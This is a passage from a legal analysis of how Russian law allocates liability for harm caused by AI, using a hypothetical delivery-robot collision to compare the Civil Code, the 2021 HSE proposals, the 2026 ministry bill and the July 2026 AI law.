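| The same, but the developer has full immunity | 900,000 | Nothing | Nothing | 2.1 million, with no valid claim for it |

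The team did not specify whether each defendant's degree of control limits what a victim can collect from it, or only determines how the defendants share the cost afterwards. The second reading is much better for the pedestrian, who could collect the full sum from the operator and its insurer. The firms would then divide the loss between themselves, as the current rules on recourse claims allow, but according to control instead of fault.

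### Immunity for developers

The outcome in the last row of the table is a real possibility because the team also proposed a "balanced system of immunities" for developers, at least in the early stages. It proposed these immunities together with compulsory liability insurance and the registration of AI systems, but did not say how they would be balanced or when the early stages would end.

This is hard to reconcile with the principle that autonomy does not reduce a developer's liability. In its chapter on investment, the team also recommends limiting the liability of participants in AI projects because nobody can guarantee what an algorithm will eventually do, even though another chapter does not accept unpredictability as an excuse. The conflict would be smaller if the investment proposal covered only what project partners owe each other, but the text does not restrict it to that.

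The two ideas can work together if the immunity does not affect victims' claims. Parliament could, for example, limit how much an operator may recover from a developer while the operator and its insurer still pay the victim in full. A complete immunity would be much worse, because the pedestrian could not sue the developer. The fund would not make up for this, since it is meant for people who already have a right to compensation.

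Kazantsev supports the immunities. He fears that few firms would develop AI if developers were liable by default, and that nobody would buy it if possessors were. Both fears are plausible, but if the law relieves both groups of liability, victims bear the loss unless insurance or a fund covers it.

### Measuring shared control

Control is also hard to measure when several firms have different kinds of it. The developer decides how the robot reacts to an obstacle and can change that overnight, the operator decides whether to send it down a crowded street, and the manufacturer chose the brakes. The 70/30 split above is arbitrary, and a judge would have little more basis for choosing one. The team lists factors that insurers should consider, including each party's influence on the system's decisions, the system's autonomy and the parties' duties, but does not say how much weight each should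 have.

The answer also depends on which moment the court considers. The developer had most of the control when the update went out, but just before the collision the operator may have been the only one able to stop the robot. The team's reasoning about the Uber accident supports considering the later moment, which would put more of the cost on the operator, while its principle about powerful developers supports considering the earlier one.

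Another problem is that firms could reduce their liability by giving up control. A developer that monitors its robots and can stop them remotely has more control than one that sells the code and has no further involvement, so it would owe more after an accident, even though its robots are probably safer. Courts could avoid this by asking how much control a careful developer would have kept, but then they would be judging whether the developer took enough care, which brings back the question of fault.

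Kazantsev would replace this weighing with a fixed order, ranking seven possible defendants for each of seven categories of AI system. The court would consider in that order whether each was at fault, and turn to liability without fault only if it could not establish anyone's fault. For systems that threaten life or health, it would start with the customer that commissioned the system, then move to the developer and then the possessor. For general-purpose systems of medium risk, it would start with the possessor.

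A fixed order is more predictable than an open-ended comparison of control, but the firms would have a strong reason to argue first about the robot's category. The pedestrian would then have to wait while the court worked through the list. Under article 1079, once the court accepts that the robot is dangerous, the pedestrian only has to find out who possessed it, which is usually much easier than finding out who was at fault.

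## Russian legislation from 2024 to 2026 and the dispute over fault

Three years after the HSE report recommended compulsory insurance, Parliament introduced it for companies and individual entrepreneurs that test AI in official experiments. These experiments, called experimental legal regimes, let firms try out a technology under an approved programme that relaxes some of the usual rules. Federal Law No. 169-FZ of 8 July 2024, which took effect in January 2025, requires each programme to include terms on insuring the participants' civil liability for harm to people's life or health, according to a legal notice on the website of Odessky district.

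The law also covers the investigation of AI incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Bill establishing Digital Innovation and AI in Experimental Legal Regimes* lists ways to track and identify the people responsible, and a commission on harm caused by AI. At the same time, Parliament made experiments easier to start, for example by dropping the requirement that the people who propose them have no criminal record.

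If the delivery robot operates under such a programme, there should be an insurer, and the records should make it easier for the pedestrian to find the developer. The commission's findings might also help to prove that the update caused the collision. The HSE team wanted to tie compulsory insurance to how dangerous a system is, but the 2024 law ties it to taking part in an experiment, so an identical robot operating outside any programme needs no insurance under this law.

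### Article 11 of the March 2026 bill

On 18 March 2026 the Ministry of Digital Development published a bill that would have set liability rules for AI generally. Paschenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Bill*, describes it as the first official draft law on AI from a federal executive body. The ministry wanted to speed up the adoption of AI, keep people and the state safe, and make Russia less dependent on foreign technology. Paschenko criticises the bill for leaving central matters, such as the criteria for classifying AI systems by risk, to later government rules.

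The bill distinguished the developer of an AI model, the operator of a system, the owner of a service and its user. The law firm BGP Litigation (2026), in *The AI Law in Russia*, calls this "chain" liability, because each party would be liable for the stage at which it could influence the outcome. The delivery company would most naturally be the system's operator.

Article 11 stated that liability follows existing Russian law, but divided that liability in proportion to each party's fault. Developers, operators and service owners would be liable only if they knew or should have known that the harmful result was possible. They would not be liable if they had taken "exhaustive measures" to prevent it and had obeyed the law. Users would be liable if they caused the result intentionally or broke the terms of use.

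Operators and users had further defences, including force majeure, the victim's intent, hidden defects in the AI and unlawful acts by others that they could not prevent. An operator that had compensated a victim could recover the money from the developer by proving that the developer's fault had caused the defect. This right is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, because an operator that owes only its own share has little to recover, and one with a hidden-defect defence would not have had to pay at all.

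In the delivery case, the faulty update is probably a hidden defect, so the operator could avoid liability. The developer would then have to show that its testing was exhaustive. This standard may be less demanding than it sounds, because under another part of the article the test was only whether reasonable diligence would have revealed the defect. If the developer met the standard, the pedestrian would get nothing from either firm.

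The table compares article 11 with the current rule for a robot that a court treats as a source of increased danger. It assumes that article 11 would have displaced the current rule, and the 80/20 split is invented.

| What the court finds | Article 1079 today | Article 11 as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm was at fault | Operator owes 3 million roubles | Pedestrian gets nothing |
| Only the developer was at fault, and it can pay | Operator owes 3 million and may recover it from the developer | Developer owes 3 million |
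| Developer 80% at fault, operator 20%, both can pay | Operator owes 3 million and may recover 2.4 million | Developer owes 2.4 million, operator 600,000 |
| The same, but the developer has only 500,000 | Pedestrian can collect 3 million from the operator | Pedestrian gets 1.1 million |

### Sukhanov's objection

Sukhanov, who rejects legal personality for AI because it has no property, wrote the most detailed criticism of article 11. He argues that AI is an object that people use, and that it meets the Supreme Court's test for a source of increased danger because people cannot fully control it. He concludes that whoever lawfully possesses it should pay even for accidental harm. He thinks the bill supports this because its general principles require people to consider how likely AI is to harm life, health or property.

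His second point is about dividing the debt. Article 1080 of the Civil Code makes people who cause harm together jointly liable, and Sukhanov stresses that this rule is mandatory and exists to protect victims. Article 11 of the bill stated that existing law would apply, but then replaced joint liability with separate shares. A victim can already ask a court to divide the debt, but the bill would have divided it automatically and left the victim with the risk that one of the firms could not pay.

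The argument about joint liability is the stronger of the two. The claim that AI in general is a source of increased danger goes too far, because the court's test also requires a raised likelihood of harm. A program that sorts holiday photographs may be hard to control fully, but it is unlikely to hurt anyone. The passage Sukhanov quotes from the bill calls for people to consider how likely harm is, but it does not assume that harm is always likely.

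Sukhanov would also extend strict liability to the developers of AI models "under certain conditions", but he doesn't say what those conditions are. In the delivery case, the pedestrian could hold the operator strictly liable on Sukhanov's reasoning, but would need another legal basis for a claim against the developer. Article 1079 applies to possessors, and a developer that has supplied an update does not possess the robot.

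Driverless transport is a practical test of his view that the existing rules are enough. Sukhanov argues that removing the driver or crew does not change a carrier's liability for passengers and cargo. The Code still presumes that the carrier is at fault if cargo is lost or damaged, which protects customers. If the delivery robot crushes a parcel in the collision, the business that promised to deliver it cannot avoid liability simply because no person was steering. But the pedestrian has no contract with anyone, so their claim still depends on article 1079.

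### The case for a fault rule

The best argument for article 11 is that "AI" covers far more than moving machines. Someone who loses money after following a chatbot's advice chose the service and could have checked the answer, unlike someone knocked down by a robot. Making providers pay for every bad result, however careful they were, would be severe and would discourage useful services that sometimes make mistakes.

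The bill would also have made fault easier to judge, because it listed what each party had to do. According to BGP Litigation, developers had to model the likely risks and document how the AI model worked and what its limits were. Operators had to test and maintain their systems, record incidents and appoint someone responsible for safety. They also had to stop using a system immediately if they found that it threatened life or health. If the delivery company's incident log showed that the robot had swerved towards people twice since the update, and the company still kept it on the street, the company could hardly argue that it had no reason to expect an accident.

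Under these duties, firms could have avoided liability by taking clearly defined precautions, which would have given careless firms a reason to improve. Strict liability also gives firms a reason to prevent accidents, but it doesn't specify which precautions the law requires.

The difficulty is in proving fault. The Civil Code ordinarily requires defendants to show that they were not at fault, but Article 11 made liability depend on what the firms knew or should have known. Sukhanov points out that this was to be established through "investigative actions". That is a term from criminal procedure, and an injured pedestrian cannot carry out such actions. BGP Litigation expected courts to need a method for finding where in the chain the failure occurred, as well as experts in how AI systems are built and run. It added that Russia had no case law on such disputes.

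The case for fault-based liability is reasonable when the parties chose to deal with each other, or when firms are dividing a loss between them. It is much weaker when the victim is a bystander, who didn't choose the robot and cannot inspect its software.

The 2021 HSE report also favoured dividing liability, but according to each party's control. Under that approach, a developer with a great deal of control might owe a large share even if it had tested an update very carefully, whereas under article 11 that care could reduce its share to nothing. BGP Litigation's account of the bill's liability rules includes none of the HSE report's protections for victims, such as insurance and a compensation fund.

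The HSE team kept strict liability for dangerous machines, so on that point it was closer to Sukhanov than to the ministry. But his objection about joint liability also applies to the HSE proposal if each firm's degree of control limits how much the victim can collect from that firm.

### The law of July 2026

Article 11 did not become law. On 23 April 2026 the presidential council on the codification of civil legislation, an expert body that reviews changes to the Civil Code, refused to support the bill. Sukhanov reports that the council also thought the bill could not replace or change the existing rules of private law.

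The State Duma, the lower house of Parliament, passed a much shorter version on 8 July as Bill No. 1271570-8. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the removal of the liability provisions to the council's criticism. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) also notes that the detailed allocation of liability was removed.

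The legal scholar Elena Butaeva (2026), in *The AI Law Recognises That Artificial Intelligence Can Be Better Than a Human*, counts eight fewer articles in the law than in its earlier version. She thinks deputies hurried because the industry had asked them not to hold up the technology. The law now deals mainly with developers, adds a few duties for website owners and does not mention users. Butaeva argues that it should have set out the rights and duties of owners, developers and users.

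The president signed the law, and the official legal portal published it on 26 July, as Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported. The main provisions of the law, now Federal Law No. 243-FZ, took effect on 1 September 2026. Others, including the duties of certain developers, take effect on 1 March 2027.

Even without the cuts, the new scope would exclude many robots. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, explain that the 13 articles cover only the development, deployment and use of large foundation models. Such a model must have at least 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), suit many tasks and serve as a basis for other software. Denuo concludes that the law does not cover computer vision and highly specialised systems. It would therefore not apply to a delivery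 robot that uses a small program to recognise obstacles.

A robot built on a large model might be covered, but its victims would gain no new right to compensation. The safety duties that begin in March 2027 may help them most. These apply to developers of "sovereign" and "national" models, two categories of Russian-controlled model that can receive state support. The developers must secure their models, set operating rules and keep technical documentation. If a developer neglected these duties, an injured pedestrian could use that as evidence of fault under the Civil Code, but would still have to show that the model caused the accident.

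### Drafts since the July law and Naumov's recent position

Lawmakers have postponed deciding who is liable for harm caused by robots. When the Duma passed its law on artificial intelligence, Kulikov and Kapranov (2026) reported in *The State Duma Has Adopted a Law on Artificial Intelligence* that rules on liability for robots' actions would come later. The codification council then set up a working group on AI, but Orlov (2026) reports in *Pavel Krasheninnikov Explained What the Working Group on AI Regulation Will Do* that the group's first concern is copyright.

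In October the Ministry of Digital Development announced six government decrees to fill in the details of the July law. *A Law for the Neural Network* (Bobrov, 2026) describes a separate expert draft, "On the Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems", that goes further, proposing new requirements for manufacturers and operators, protection for users and a way of allocating responsibility for AI errors. The draft is only a proposal, so a court could not apply it to the delivery accident.

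*Ten Ideas for a Draft Law on Safe Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2026) attributes the draft law in its title to a working group of the Federation Council, the upper house of Parliament. The article highlights ideas including safety requirements, a right to opt out of AI and ways to train models without changing existing law. Its abstract mentions neither liability nor insurance. The article cites Naumov's work, including a paper he wrote with Neznamov on the 2017 convention, but this doesn't show that Naumov helped write the draft.

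Naumov's own recent comments have been about the wider legal system. In June 2026 he spoke at the St Petersburg International Legal Forum as a professor at Kutafin Moscow State Law University. RAPSI's *Digital Legislation Must Be Systematised and Codified* (2026) reports that he wanted the state to organise its scattered rules on information technology, settle the terminology and then codify the rules. He argued that people would trust the technology only if information was complete, reliable and protected against loss. He also wanted the state to decide on its goals and asked, with admitted exaggeration, whether it planned to catch up with OpenAI and Claude or close its digital borders.

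The reported remarks do not cover compensation, but protecting data against loss would help accident victims, who often need a machine's records to prove their case. Sukhanov disagrees with the larger plan. He sees no separate field of "digital law" that needs a code because, in his view, existing civil law institutions can handle most of the issues digital technology raises. On liability, Naumov's 2016 draft with Arkhipov was closer to Sukhanov's approach, since it put the new rules into the Civil Code.

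### The delivery robot in December 2026

The pedestrian's claim still depends on the Civil Code. If the court treats the robot as a source of increased danger, the operator owes the full 3 million roubles, and the operator's care in installing the update is no defence. If the court treats it as an ordinary object, the pedestrian has to link the update to the collision, and the developer can then avoid liability by proving that it took care. The pedestrian's lawyer can cite Sukhanov's article to argue that the robot is a source of increased danger, but the court does not have to accept that argument.

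An experimental programme would improve the pedestrian's chances of collecting the money, but it would not make the robot a source of increased danger. If the court decided that the robot was not one and that the operator had taken proper care, insurance covering only the operator's liability would pay nothing.
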